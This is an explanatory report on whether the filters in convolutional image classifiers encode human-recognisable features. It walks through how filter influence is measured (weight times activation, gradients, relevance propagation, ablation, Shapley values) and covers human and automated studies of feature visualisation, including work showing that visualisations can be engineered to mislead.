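# Do the filters a convolutional network relies on encode features that people recognise?

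## What is a convolutional filter, and what are its influence and its meaning?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a machine-learning system, used mostly for images, that turns a grid of numbers, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label. CNNs became the standard tool of computer vision after one won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand classes. Transformers, a newer design, have since replaced CNNs in some uses.

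A CNN computes with filters, which are small grids of numbers called weights. Each filter responds strongly to one kind of local pattern, such as an edge or a patch of fur. Training sets the weights by adjusting them over many labelled examples until the network's outputs mostly match the labels. Engineers therefore know exactly how each filter computes its response, but often don't know what pattern it responds to. Research papers also call a filter a unit, a channel or a neuron, and this report treats the terms as interchangeable.

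### From pixels to a class score

The operation that gives the network its name is plain arithmetic. As Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe it, the filter slides across the input, and at each position the computer multiplies every weight by the input number beneath it and adds up the products. Take a picture of four by four pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, that has a white square in its top right corner, and a filter of two by two weights:

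```
image         filter       feature map
0 0 1 1       -1  1        0 2 0
0 0 1 1       -1  1        0 1 0
0 0 0 0                    0 0 0
0 0 0 0
```

At the top left, the filter covers four black pixels, and the sum is 0. One step to the right, it covers a black column and a white column, which gives (−1×0) + (1×1) + (−1×0) + (1×1) = 2. After one more step, it covers four white pixels, and the negative and positive weights cancel to give 0. The filter fits in three positions across and three down. A filter of width k on an input of width i yields an output of width (i − k) + 1 if it moves one pixel at a time and the input has no padding.

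The grid of results is called the feature map, and each number in it is an activation, which measures how strongly the filter responds at that position. Here the activation is 2 where a dark area meets a light one to its right, 1 where that edge ends, and 0 everywhere else. The filter detects vertical edges, but only those with the dark side on the left. In a mirror image of the picture, the 2 would become −2, and most networks then set negative values to zero.

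A layer contains many filters, each of which produces a feature map. Each filter in the next layer takes all of these maps as input. It has a separate slice of weights for each map and adds the slices' results at each position. A second-layer filter can thus combine a map of vertical edges with a map of horizontal edges and respond to corners. Some filters many layers later respond to dogs' heads or bicycle wheels. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, found that the early layers can separate broad groups of classes after a few passes through the training data, while the later layers need many more passes to develop detectors for single classes.

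Along the way, pooling shrinks the maps by replacing each region with its average or its largest value. Many networks end by pooling each of the last feature maps over its whole area, which leaves one number per filter. The score for a class is then a weighted sum of those numbers. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, write it as

S_c = Σ_k w_k^c F_k

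where F_k is the pooled activation of filter k and w_k^c is the weight that connects this filter to class c. (They leave out a constant term, which made little or no difference to accuracy.) The score S_c is the logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits of all the classes into probabilities. Some older networks, such as AlexNet and VGG, have further layers between the last feature maps and the logits. When Zhou and colleagues took those layers out, accuracy in most cases fell by only one or two per cent.

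Suppose a network has just four filters in its last layer, and its input is a photograph of a boat at sea with a dog on deck. One filter responds to hulls, one to open water, one to a pattern that nobody can put a name to, and one to dogs' faces. With invented numbers, the logit for "boat" might be

(2.0 × 1.5) + (3.0 × 0.9) + (1.2 × 2.0) + (2.5 × 0) = 3.0 + 2.7 + 2.4 + 0 = 8.1

If the logit is 8.1 for "boat" and 5.1 for "aeroplane", softmax makes "boat" about twenty times as probable, because the ratio of the two probabilities is e³, which is roughly 20.

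### Influence and meaning

The influence of a filter is how much an output depends on it. In the last layer, the sum that produces each score shows this directly. The hull filter adds 3.0 to the boat score, and the dog filter adds nothing. There is no such sum for filters deeper inside the network, so researchers often use ablation, switching a filter off and recording what changes. Separately from its influence, a filter has meaning if people can say what it responds to.

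A filter can activate strongly without influencing a given output. The dog filter has the second-highest pooled activation of the four but no effect on the boat score. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, also observed in real networks that the images that activate a filter most are not always those in which it is useful to the prediction. A filter's influence also depends on which output is considered. The dog filter presumably has a large effect on the logit for "dog".

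Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured the meaning and influence of one filter in an AlexNet that they had trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. To find its meaning, they collected the images to which the filter responded most strongly and marked the regions responsible, which showed beds. To measure its influence, they set its weights to zero. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 15 points on bedrooms and by 23 on youth hostels. Overall accuracy alone would therefore have been a poor measure of this filter's influence.

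Earlier researchers looked at overall accuracy, and some drew pessimistic conclusions about recognisable filters in general. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarises ablation work in which a network's accuracy on new data had either no correlation or a negative one with the class selectivity of its filters, that is, how differently they respond to different classes. On that measure, selective filters were no more important than confusing ones. The bed filter suggests that a filter's importance depends heavily on which output one measures. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), reviewing both lines of work in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, conclude that a filter's selectivity and its causal contribution are separate questions. They compare this to the human brain, where scientists can read the category of a seen object from activity across much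 of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise it.

In newer networks, the information that can be read from a layer may not be the information the network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers trained to count objects. These networks cut an image into patches and carry a list of numbers for each. In the last layer, a simple classifier could read the count from the patches that showed the objects, but replacing those patches' numbers with ones from another run no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement flipped the answer, although the classifier could recover little about the count there. The parallel with filters is loose, since a classifier's ability to extract a count differs from a person's ability to name a pattern. Still, the results caution against assuming that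 a network uses the information that can be read from it, or that the information it uses can be read.

### Two tests of meaning

When people call a filter "meaningful", they often conflate the claim that it responds to something nameable with the claim that an expert would use that thing for the task. For example, a filter for grass in a network that labels farm animals passes the first test, because anyone can name grass. It fails the second for the class "cow", because a farmer identifies a cow by looking at the animal.

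The boat classifier's four filters come out as follows.

| The filter responds to | Contribution to "boat" | Can people name it? | Would an expert use it for "boat"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| hulls | 3.0 | yes | yes |
| open water | 2.7 | yes | at most as a hint |
| an unnameable pattern | 2.4 | no | nobody can judge |
| dogs' faces | 0 | yes | no |

A filter can also be both unnameable and without influence, but then little hangs on it.

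The cow on the beach is the stock example in this field, but it comes from only three photographs, which Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) put through a commercial tagging service in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. The service tagged "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 in an Alpine pasture, but left it out of its top five tags for the two pictures taken by the sea. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, retold the example as one about a CNN trained to tell camels from cows. Beery and colleagues' actual experiment used wildlife cameras and a CNN called Inception-v3, which had an error rate of 19% at the camera sites it had trained on and 41% at new sites. When they cropped the pictures to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%, so the rate at new sites was still more than double. This is good evidence that surroundings matter to such networks, including what remains of them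 inside the crop, but it does not identify a grass filter, or any other filter, as the cause.

The second test uses the terms "core" and "spurious". A core feature is part of the target object. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) gives the example of an otter's fur. A spurious feature tends to occur with the target but is not part of it. Singla and Feizi give the example of fingers for the class "band aid".

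The distinction between core and spurious features is not always sharp. Singla and Feizi define core features as those that are "always" part of the object, which would exclude a boat's sail because many boats have none. In practice, they asked people only whether a feature lay on the main object, on a separate object or in the background, and a sail counts as core under that test. *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts* (2023) calls the usual definition "a bit vague" and widens it to anything perceivably part of the object, even a gymnast's third leg in a faulty AI-generated picture. The looser definition is more useful for judging filters.

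An artefact is a trace of how people made or prepared the data, such as a watermark or a ruler in the frame. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found that about a fifth of the horse pictures in a standard photograph collection carried a source tag in a lower corner. An older type of classifier, not a neural network, had come to rely on the tag. When they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The same classifier recognised boats by the water beneath them. The CNN they tested alongside it did not use the tag, and it recognised boats by their outline, even a wreck on dry land. To recognise aeroplanes, however, the CNN used the padding added to make oblong pictures square. In aeroplane pictures, this padding is mostly plain blue.

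Water and a source tag are both poor evidence for what an object is, but water is the better of the two. Boats do float, so water will remain a helpful hint in new photographs, whereas the tag is worthless outside the collection it came from. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) makes this point. When a spectacled bear's facial markings are half hidden, its surroundings make it easier to identify, and a person might well use those surroundings too. The same habit misleads when a cheetah in fresh snow looks like a possible snow leopard. Whether a background filter fails the second test therefore depends on the task and on how much the network relies on the filter.

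A network can also rely on a core feature and still go wrong. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks of the time labelled an elephant. Skin is part of an elephant, but the networks largely ignored the overall shape, and inspecting a skin filter by itself would not reveal that. Geirhos and colleagues are also cautious about using experts as the yardstick, because in medicine one may want a system that does better than people, and such a system might rely on real signs that no specialist has yet learned to use.

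### Why people inspect the top filters

What a filter encodes matters in practice because accuracy on test images cannot show whether a network is right for the right reasons. If cows usually appear on grass in the training images, and the test images come from the same source, a network can score well by detecting grass. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) still lists backgrounds, co-occurring objects and acquisition artefacts among the cues that image classifiers frequently exploit. Spielman and Zwolak (2026) use CNNs to find waves called solitons in images of ultracold gas. In *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?*, they ask whether the evidence behind a label "aligns" with the physics, since flaws in the imaging can produce dips that look just like solitons.

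A heat map shows which pixels were important, but not always what about them mattered. When Achtibat and colleagues examined a network's classification of a woodpecker, the map highlighted the head but didn't show whether the colour or the shape of the markings had counted. Examining filters can provide that information, but there are far too many to examine one by one. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, therefore automate the sorting of a network's components into valid, spurious and unexpected ones. Singla and Feizi took the simpler approach of showing people a short list. From the 2,048 filters in their network's last layer, they picked the five with the highest average contribution for each class and asked people whether each one responded to the object or to something else. These judgements depend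 on the ranking used to choose the five filters and on whether people could tell what they were looking at.

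## How is a filter's contribution to an output measured?

Singla and Feizi chose five filters per class using one measure of contribution. Several other measures exist, and they can rank the same filters very differently. Whether a network's most influential filters are recognisable may therefore depend on the measure used.

### Activation times weight

The simplest measure is a filter's own term in the sum that produces the logit, w_k^c F_k, or weight times pooled activation. To get one figure per class instead of one per image, Singla and Feizi took the training images that their network assigned to the class and averaged each filter's pooled activation over them:

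importance of filter k for class c = w_k^c × (mean of F_k over those images)

This figure is an exact share of the average logit if the network averages each of its last feature maps over the whole area and then applies a single linear layer. The network studied, a ResNet-50, meets both conditions. However, averaging over images hides how a filter's contribution varies between them. A filter that adds 10 to one boat picture in ten and nothing to the others gets the same figure as a filter that adds 1 to every boat picture.

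Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMiner*, a study of mammograms, used the highest activation anywhere in the map instead of the average:

influence of filter k on class c = w_k^c × (maximum activation of k)

Their ResNet-152 also averages its maps, so this product is only a proxy. Suppose two filters have a weight of 1 and seven-by-seven maps. One has an activation of 9.8 at a single position and 0 elsewhere, and the other has an activation of 2 everywhere. Judged by its maximum, the first filter is almost five times as influential. But its average is only 0.2, so the second filter adds ten times as much to the logit. The proxy therefore overstates the influence of filters for small, sharp patterns relative to filters for broad textures.

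When a network pools by taking the maximum, the filter's maximum activation is the right number to use. Dhuri, Hanasoge and colleagues (2020) built a network of this kind for images of the Sun in *Application and interpretation of deep learning for identifying pre-emergence magnetic-field patterns*. In earlier layers, multiplying a filter's pooled activation by a weight does not give its share of the logit, because no single weight connects the filter to the class.

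### The largest contributor need not decide

Even a filter's exact share of the logit can mislead. Suppose a water filter adds 2.0 to the score for "boat" and 1.9 to the score for "duck", while a hull filter adds 1.2 to "boat" and nothing to "duck". The hull filter does more to favour "boat" over "duck", although the water filter adds more to the "boat" score.

| | Boat | Duck | Boat's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
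| Both filters on | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Water filter off | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Hull filter off | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

The water filter is the largest contributor to "boat", but removing it barely changes the lead. If these are the only two classes, the probability of "boat" goes from 79% to 77%. Without the hull filter it drops to 52%, which is close to a coin toss. The hull filter decides between the two classes because a filter's effect on the lead is the difference between its two contributions:

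effect on the lead of "boat" over "duck" = (w_k^boat − w_k^duck) × F_k

That comes to 0.1 for the water filter and 1.2 for the hull filter. But the result depends on the rival class. If neither filter adds anything to "aeroplane", "boat" leads "aeroplane" by 3.2, and removing the water filter reduces that lead more than removing the hull filter does.

A more fundamental problem with judging a filter's importance from a single logit is that softmax responds only to differences between logits. One could therefore subtract the same amount from all of a filter's class weights without changing any probability. If that amount reduced the water filter's contribution to "duck" to 0, its contribution to "boat" would be 0.1, so the network's top contributor would become negligible with no change in the network's behaviour. Training methods that penalise large weights tend to keep such common offsets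 small, but a high contribution to one class is still weak evidence that a filter determines the network's answer.

Contributions can also be negative. If a filter that detects wings has a weight of −0.8 for "boat", every wing in the picture lowers the boat score. A list of the five highest contributions omits this filter, even though evidence against a class can determine the network's answer as much as evidence for it.

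Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* that, in the earlier layers of a ResNet-50, filters that raised the score a lot at some positions in the image tended to lower it a lot at others. This pattern weakened towards the end of the network. It complicates measurement because a filter that adds 5 in one place and takes away 4.9 in another has a total of only 0.1, despite its large effect at both positions.

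### Tracing a score back to earlier layers

For filters deeper inside the network, the nearest equivalent of a weight is the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as an activation changes. Multiplying the two and adding up over all positions in the feature map gives

contribution of filter k to class c ≈ Σ h × ∂S_c/∂h

where h is the activation at one position. In the last layer of an average-pooled network, this formula gives back w_k^c F_k exactly.

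Elsewhere the gradient-based measure can fail badly, because a gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change. Suppose the later layers cap the score, so that it equals the filter's activation h up to 1 and then stays at 1. If h is 2, a small change in h has no effect on the score, so the gradient and the measured contribution are both 0. Yet switching the filter off would lower the score from 1 to 0.

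A method called Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline, often zero, to the actual activations. In the capped example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 gives the correct contribution of 1. The contributions across a whole layer add up to the difference between the actual score and the score at the baseline. Melander and colleagues used this method, with ten steps along the path, to compute contributions for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. At every layer they examined, fewer filters had sizeable contributions than had sizeable activations.

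Layer-wise relevance propagation takes another route. It starts with the class score and divides it among the activations of the layer before, then divides each of those shares in turn, and so on back to the image. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, give the basic rule. If activation i supplies an amount z_ij of the input to activation j in the next layer, and z_j is the sum of all the inputs to j, then i receives this part of j's relevance R_j:

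R_(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

Each unit passes its relevance back to the units in the previous layer, in proportion to the input it got from each. For example, if a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs are 3 and 1, it passes back 4.5 and 1.5. A unit's relevance is the sum of what it receives from the whole next layer, and a filter's relevance is the sum over all positions in its map.

When inputs have opposite signs, the same rule can assign them contributions larger than the amount being divided. Inputs of 3 and −2, for example, total 1, so the rule divides 6 into 18 and −12. Researchers have devised modified rules to address this. One counts only the positive inputs, which here gives 6 and 0. The second input then goes from strong evidence against the class to no evidence, although the network has not changed.

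Choosing among these rules depends partly on the user's judgment. *REACH* (2026) notes that the simplest rule amounts to multiplying activation by gradient in networks that set negative values to zero, so it shares the weaknesses of that product. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) cites an analysis that found no single rule ideal, so users have to design a combination by hand. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026), the constants that the network adds along the way absorbed 17% of the relevance under one rule and 9% under another. The paper cautions that such shares describe how relevance flows under the chosen rule and are "not a causal test of the units".

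### Switching a filter off

Ablation is a causal test. Applied to a class score, it gives

effect of filter k on class c = S_c (intact) − S_c (filter k off)

A filter can be turned off in several ways. Setting a last-layer filter to zero in an average-pooled network removes exactly w_k^c F_k from the class score. Setting it to its mean over many images removes only w_k^c × (F_k − mean of F_k). If the water filter adds 2.0 to the boat score for this image and 0.5 on average, the first method gives an effect of 2.0 and the second an effect of 1.5. Both are valid, but the first measures the effect of the filter's whole response, while the second measures only the effect of how its response to this image differs from its average response.

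The next choice is whether to record the change in a class score or in accuracy. The score reflects every shift, whereas accuracy reflects only the images whose predicted label changes. In the boat picture, "boat" stays ahead when either filter is removed, so measuring accuracy would show no effect for either one. Zhou and colleagues recorded three kinds of accuracy drop for each filter: the drop over all images, the drop for each class, and the largest drop for any class. When every class has the same number of test images, the overall drop is the average of the class drops. In the network with the bed filter, which has 365 classes, a loss of 23 points on one class alone lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

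The largest drop in accuracy for any single class can overstate a filter's contribution. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so one changed answer moves a class's accuracy by two percentage points. Because this measure takes the largest of a thousand such noisy figures, it will tend to be high even for a filter that does little.

### Unnatural inputs

Later layers learn from the activations of the intact network, so ablating a filter by holding it at zero may give them patterns they have never received. Some of the damage may then come from the unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of information.

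Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that fixing filters at their mean activation hurt their image classifiers more than setting them to zero, although the mean might seem the gentler replacement. They therefore used zero. A likely explanation is that many filters in such networks output zero for most images, so a constant faint response across the whole map is less normal for them than zero.

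Work on transformers, mostly language models, suggests the opposite. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that zero was the harsher replacement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model", since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), a model stays closer to its usual activations with the mean or with resampling, which uses the component's activation from another input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses the constant that least harms the model's performance, so that less of the remaining damage comes from a poor replacement. None of these results shows which method is best for a given CNN, so it makes sense to try more than one and check whether the ranking of filters stays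 the same.

Ablation can show that a network currently relies on a filter, but not that the task requires that filter. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed a quarter of the filters from either of the two most sensitive layers of the CNN VGG-19. After one further pass through the training data, the network was back within one percentage point of its original accuracy, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among its top five. Another set of filters might therefore do the job nearly as well.

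### Redundant filters

Ablating filters one at a time can miss important ones. Suppose two filters detect hulls, and the boat score is 3 if at least one of them responds. Removing either one leaves the score at 3, so neither appears to have any influence, even though removing both lowers the score to 0.

Meyes and colleagues studied a non-convolutional network trained to read handwritten digits, which was small enough for them to test its units in pairs. Removing two units together often did more damage than the sum of removing each separately. For one pair, the network misread more than half of all sixes only when both units were removed. Some removals also improved recognition of particular digits. One improved recognition of fives by 5.7 points, although it cut overall accuracy by 25.4 points.

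Dropout, a common training technique, is a reason to expect redundancy in many networks. It switches off random units at each step, so a network that keeps its information in one place does badly in training. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network could avoid this by copying the information to several units, up to the number that the dropout rate makes necessary.

To measure how far two filters depend on each other, one can compare all four combinations of on and off. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, do this for sets of filters A and B in two different layers:

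joint contribution = S(intact) − S(A off) − S(B off) + S(both off)

For the two hull detectors, the same arithmetic gives 3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −3, and the negative sign indicates redundancy. If the score instead required both filters, the result would be 3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 3. When the two filters' contributions to the score add, as they do in the last layer, the result is 0. The filters can still be redundant for the predicted label, because a class with a large lead may remain the top prediction when either filter is removed but not when both are.

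### Shapley values

Testing every pair is laborious, and redundancy may involve more than two filters. The Shapley value, which game theorists devised for sharing a group's winnings fairly among its members, takes all combinations into account. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied it to filters:

φ_i = (1/n) Σ_S [V(S with i) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

Here n is the number of filters, S runs over every subset of the filters other than i, and V(S) is the network's performance with only the filters in S switched on. C(n−1, |S|) is the number of subsets of the same size as S, and dividing by it gives each size equal weight. The result is the average fall in performance when filter i is switched off, taken over every order in which the filters can be switched off one by one.

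Removing the first of the two hull detectors does not lower the output, and removing the second lowers it by 3. Each filter is removed second in half of the orders, so each gets a value of 1.5. Single ablation gave both of them a value of 0.

Ghorbani and Zou chose this formula because it is the only one that divides the total performance among the filters and meets three conditions. A filter that never makes any difference gets 0, two interchangeable filters get the same value, and when two performance measures are added together, each filter's value is the sum of its values under the two measures. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the formula to rank the units of networks that learn one task after another.

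Exact calculation is infeasible for a large network. Inception-v3, the main CNN in Ghorbani and Zou's study, has 17,216 filters before its logits, so it has 2^17,216 subsets of filters. Ghorbani and Zou estimated the values from random orders of the filters, with two shortcuts. Once so many filters were off that performance fell below a threshold, they counted all further losses as zero. They also stopped sampling any filter once it was clearly inside or outside the top 100. Each shortcut made the calculation roughly ten times faster. They switched a filter off by fixing its output at its mean, and did not retrain the network.

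The values were concentrated in a few filters. Removing the ten filters with the highest values cut Inception-v3's accuracy on ImageNet from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty cut it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. The top 100 included more filters from early layers than from late ones, which makes sense for a measure based on overall accuracy, since every class depends on the early layers.

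To find the filters that matter to a single class, such as "zebra", Ghorbani and Zou first excluded those that mattered most to overall accuracy. Removing the top forty remaining filters then badly damaged recognition of that class but left overall accuracy intact. A filter's contribution can also be negative. In a network that classified faces by gender, switching off the filters with the most negative contributions raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%.

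A filter's Shapley value still depends on which output is chosen. In the earlier example, with "off" meaning zero, the water filter gets 2.0 and the hull filter 1.2 when the output is the boat score. When the output is boat's lead over duck, the water filter gets 0.1 and the hull filter still gets 1.2. In Inception-v3, the ranking of filters by their Shapley value for accuracy had a correlation of only 0.3 with the ranking by their value to an attacker who alters images to fool the network. The Shapley value also worsens the problem of unnatural inputs, because most of the subsets in its formula leave out thousands of filters.

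### How well the measures agree

Researchers usually compare measures by removing the top-ranked filters and seeing how quickly the output degrades. By this test, activation alone does poorly. Dreyer and colleagues found that relevance identified the important filters better than activation did in networks that locate objects, especially when a picture contained several objects. Melander and colleagues also found that, in their ResNet-50, it took fewer removals to stop the network recognising a class when filters were grouped by contribution rather than by activation.

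In Ghorbani and Zou's own tests, the Shapley value did better than single ablation, the size of a filter's weights, the size of its response, and conductance, which extends Integrated Gradients to units inside the network. Removing the ten filters ranked highest for "carousel" reduced accuracy on that class to 20% with the Shapley ranking and 64% with the conductance ranking. However, they show results for only four classes, and a test that removes filters suits a measure that is also calculated by removing them.

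More recently, Xiong and colleagues used 100 ImageNet images to test how well several measures predicted the joint contribution of filters in two layers of a CNN called VGG16. Their own measure, which follows the relevance that passes through both filters, had a correlation of 0.53 with the joint contribution. Adding up the two filters' separate relevances gave a correlation of practically zero, as did adding up their activations, so a ranking of single filters gives almost no information about which ones work in combination. The effect of removing both filters at once had a correlation of only 0.04, because it mixes what they do together with what each does alone.

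The size of a weight is also an unreliable guide. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, compared the largest 10% of a network's weights with the 10% whose removal most reduced accuracy. The two groups overlapped by about 25% at most, compared with 10% expected by chance. However, they removed single weights rather than whole filters, and Zhou and colleagues had found that the total size of a filter's weights did help predict the damage from removing the filter.

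Gradient-based estimates can also differ from ablation results. *Shannon observables* (2025) compared one such estimate, Taylor saliency, with the damage from removing single units in small digit classifiers. Within each layer, the rank correlation was between 0.20 and 0.30. Those layers had only five units each, so this is weak evidence about large CNNs. But it is still a reason to check a gradient-based list of top filters by switching some of them off, both singly and together.

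## How can one tell what a filter responds to?

Ranking filters by influence does not show what they detect. To find out, researchers look at the images that activate a filter most, synthesise an image that activates it even more, compare its feature maps with labelled regions of photographs, or have a second AI model write a label for the filter. The main weakness of these methods is that they mostly use the filter's strongest activations.

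### The most activating images

The simplest method is to run many images through the network, sort them by the filter's activation and look at the top few. Zhou and colleagues identified their bed filter this way. Sorting requires one number per image, usually the mean or the maximum of the feature map. Here too, the maximum favours small, sharp patterns over broad textures.

A filter's top images can mislead even when they look alike. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, give the example of a filter whose top images show planes in the sky. The filter may detect planes, or only planes with sky around them, and one cannot tell which from the images alone. The top images also depend on the collection they are drawn from. A filter for lettering will look like a filter for shop signs if the only lettering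 in the collection is on shop signs.

### Synthesised images

Feature visualisation is meant to separate the cause from its usual company. The computer starts with random noise, calculates how the filter's activation would change with each pixel, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation. It then repeats this step many times:

new image = old image + step size × ∂(activation)/∂(image)

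In principle, an image synthesised to activate a filter contains only what the filter responds to. Photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always include dogs' faces, but a synthesised image could show the eyes alone.

The plain procedure tends to produce noisy patterns that activate the filter strongly but mean nothing to people. Researchers therefore add constraints, such as randomly shifting and rotating the image between steps, to favour patterns that still activate the filter after these changes. The constraints make the images easier to read, but they also make the images' appearance depend partly on the researchers' choices.

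### Can people predict a filter's behaviour?

If these displays convey what a filter responds to, people who see them should be able to predict its activation on new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with the CNN Inception V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images, either synthesised or photographs, that activated a filter very strongly or very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time with synthesised references and 92% with reference photographs, where chance was 50%. They also answered almost four seconds faster with reference photographs. In a second experiment, people familiar with CNNs did no better than laypeople.

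These scores are high, but the task was designed to be easy. The new photographs came from the two extremes of the filter's range, so a participant could succeed by noticing a general resemblance. Someone shown nine photographs of ski slopes will pick a tenth over one of a teapot without knowing whether the filter responds to snow, skis or pine trees.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used a harder test, which required people to know which part of an image mattered. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a filter in the same network and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different area. In one copy the patch was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated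 the filter more. Each of five groups of 50 crowd workers saw a different kind of reference image, and two of the researchers also took the test.

| Reference images | Crowd workers correct | Researchers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesised | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the key patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Synthesised images helped people no more than photographs did, although they should have had the advantage in this test. People scored only seven points higher with either kind of reference image than with none. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have scored 63%. The test may be somewhat too harsh, since a square of fixed size cannot neatly cover a dog's eye, and in some pairs the two activations differed little. Still, the results suggest that people who can match a filter's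 top images often don't know what in those images activates the filter.

The task is no easier with newer and larger networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the easier, two-photograph test on 767 units from nine networks, including transformers and a ResNet-50 trained on 400 million images. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for every network. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest network tested. Synthesised references were less helpful for all nine.

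The same study also used a slightly harder test on filters from two ResNet-50s, in which participants judged photographs from around the 99th percentile of a filter's activations instead of the most extreme ones. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs and almost to chance when they were synthesised images. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The activations formed a single distribution that tapered off smoothly, with no sign that the top images were a separate group with its own cause, which would have made them unfair references for the rest.

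Human tests are too expensive to run on every filter. By Zimmermann and colleagues' estimate, testing the roughly seven thousand units of GoogLeNet would cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a model of how similar two images look to people. For each new photograph q, the computer calculates

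Δ(q) = (mean similarity to the strongly activating references) − (mean similarity to the weakly activating ones)

The larger the Δ of the correct photograph compared with that of the wrong one, the higher the estimated probability of a correct choice. A filter's score is this probability averaged over 20 pairs. The scores correlated at 0.80 with human results for single units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data would allow. The researchers also used the score to predict which untested units in two networks would be easiest and hardest, and new participants did much better on the units predicted to be easy.

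Researchers used the automated score to compare more than 70 million units in 835 vision models and found that the more accurate models tended to have less interpretable units. However, the score has the same limits as the test it imitates. A high score means that the images producing a filter's most extreme responses resemble one another, but people may still be unable to name what those images share or identify which part of them the filter responds to.

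*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares EnergyDPS, a new method for synthesising images, with two earlier methods on 100 features that a second network had extracted from a vision model's activations. Four people and two AI models rated how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept, without knowing which method had made them. EnergyDPS came first with all six raters. This is evidence that its images are clearer, but a clear image can still be a wrong explanation of a feature, and the raters did not have to predict any activations.

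### How far synthesised images can mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that an image synthesised to visualise a filter can have nothing to do with what the filter does on photographs. They added a small circuit to Inception V1, with a classifier that distinguished photographs from synthesised images. The circuit passed on the activation of, say, a feather unit when the input was a photograph, and that of a doughnut unit when the input was synthesised. Anyone who visualised the new unit would see doughnuts, although it responded to feathers in photographs. The researchers did this to the whole last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, they made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same image, with no loss of accuracy.

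Such circuits have to be built deliberately, so a result from an unaltered Inception V1 is more worrying. Geirhos and colleagues synthesised images for the units of the last layer, each of which stands for a known class. They then compared how these images and photographs activated earlier layers. If the synthesised cat shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same filters as a photograph of a cat. Through the first two thirds of the network, its activations resembled those for cat photographs no more than the activations for photographs of unrelated classes did. The similarity rose only in the last third. The network thus produced the same final output for the synthesised images as for photographs, but processed them in a largely different way.

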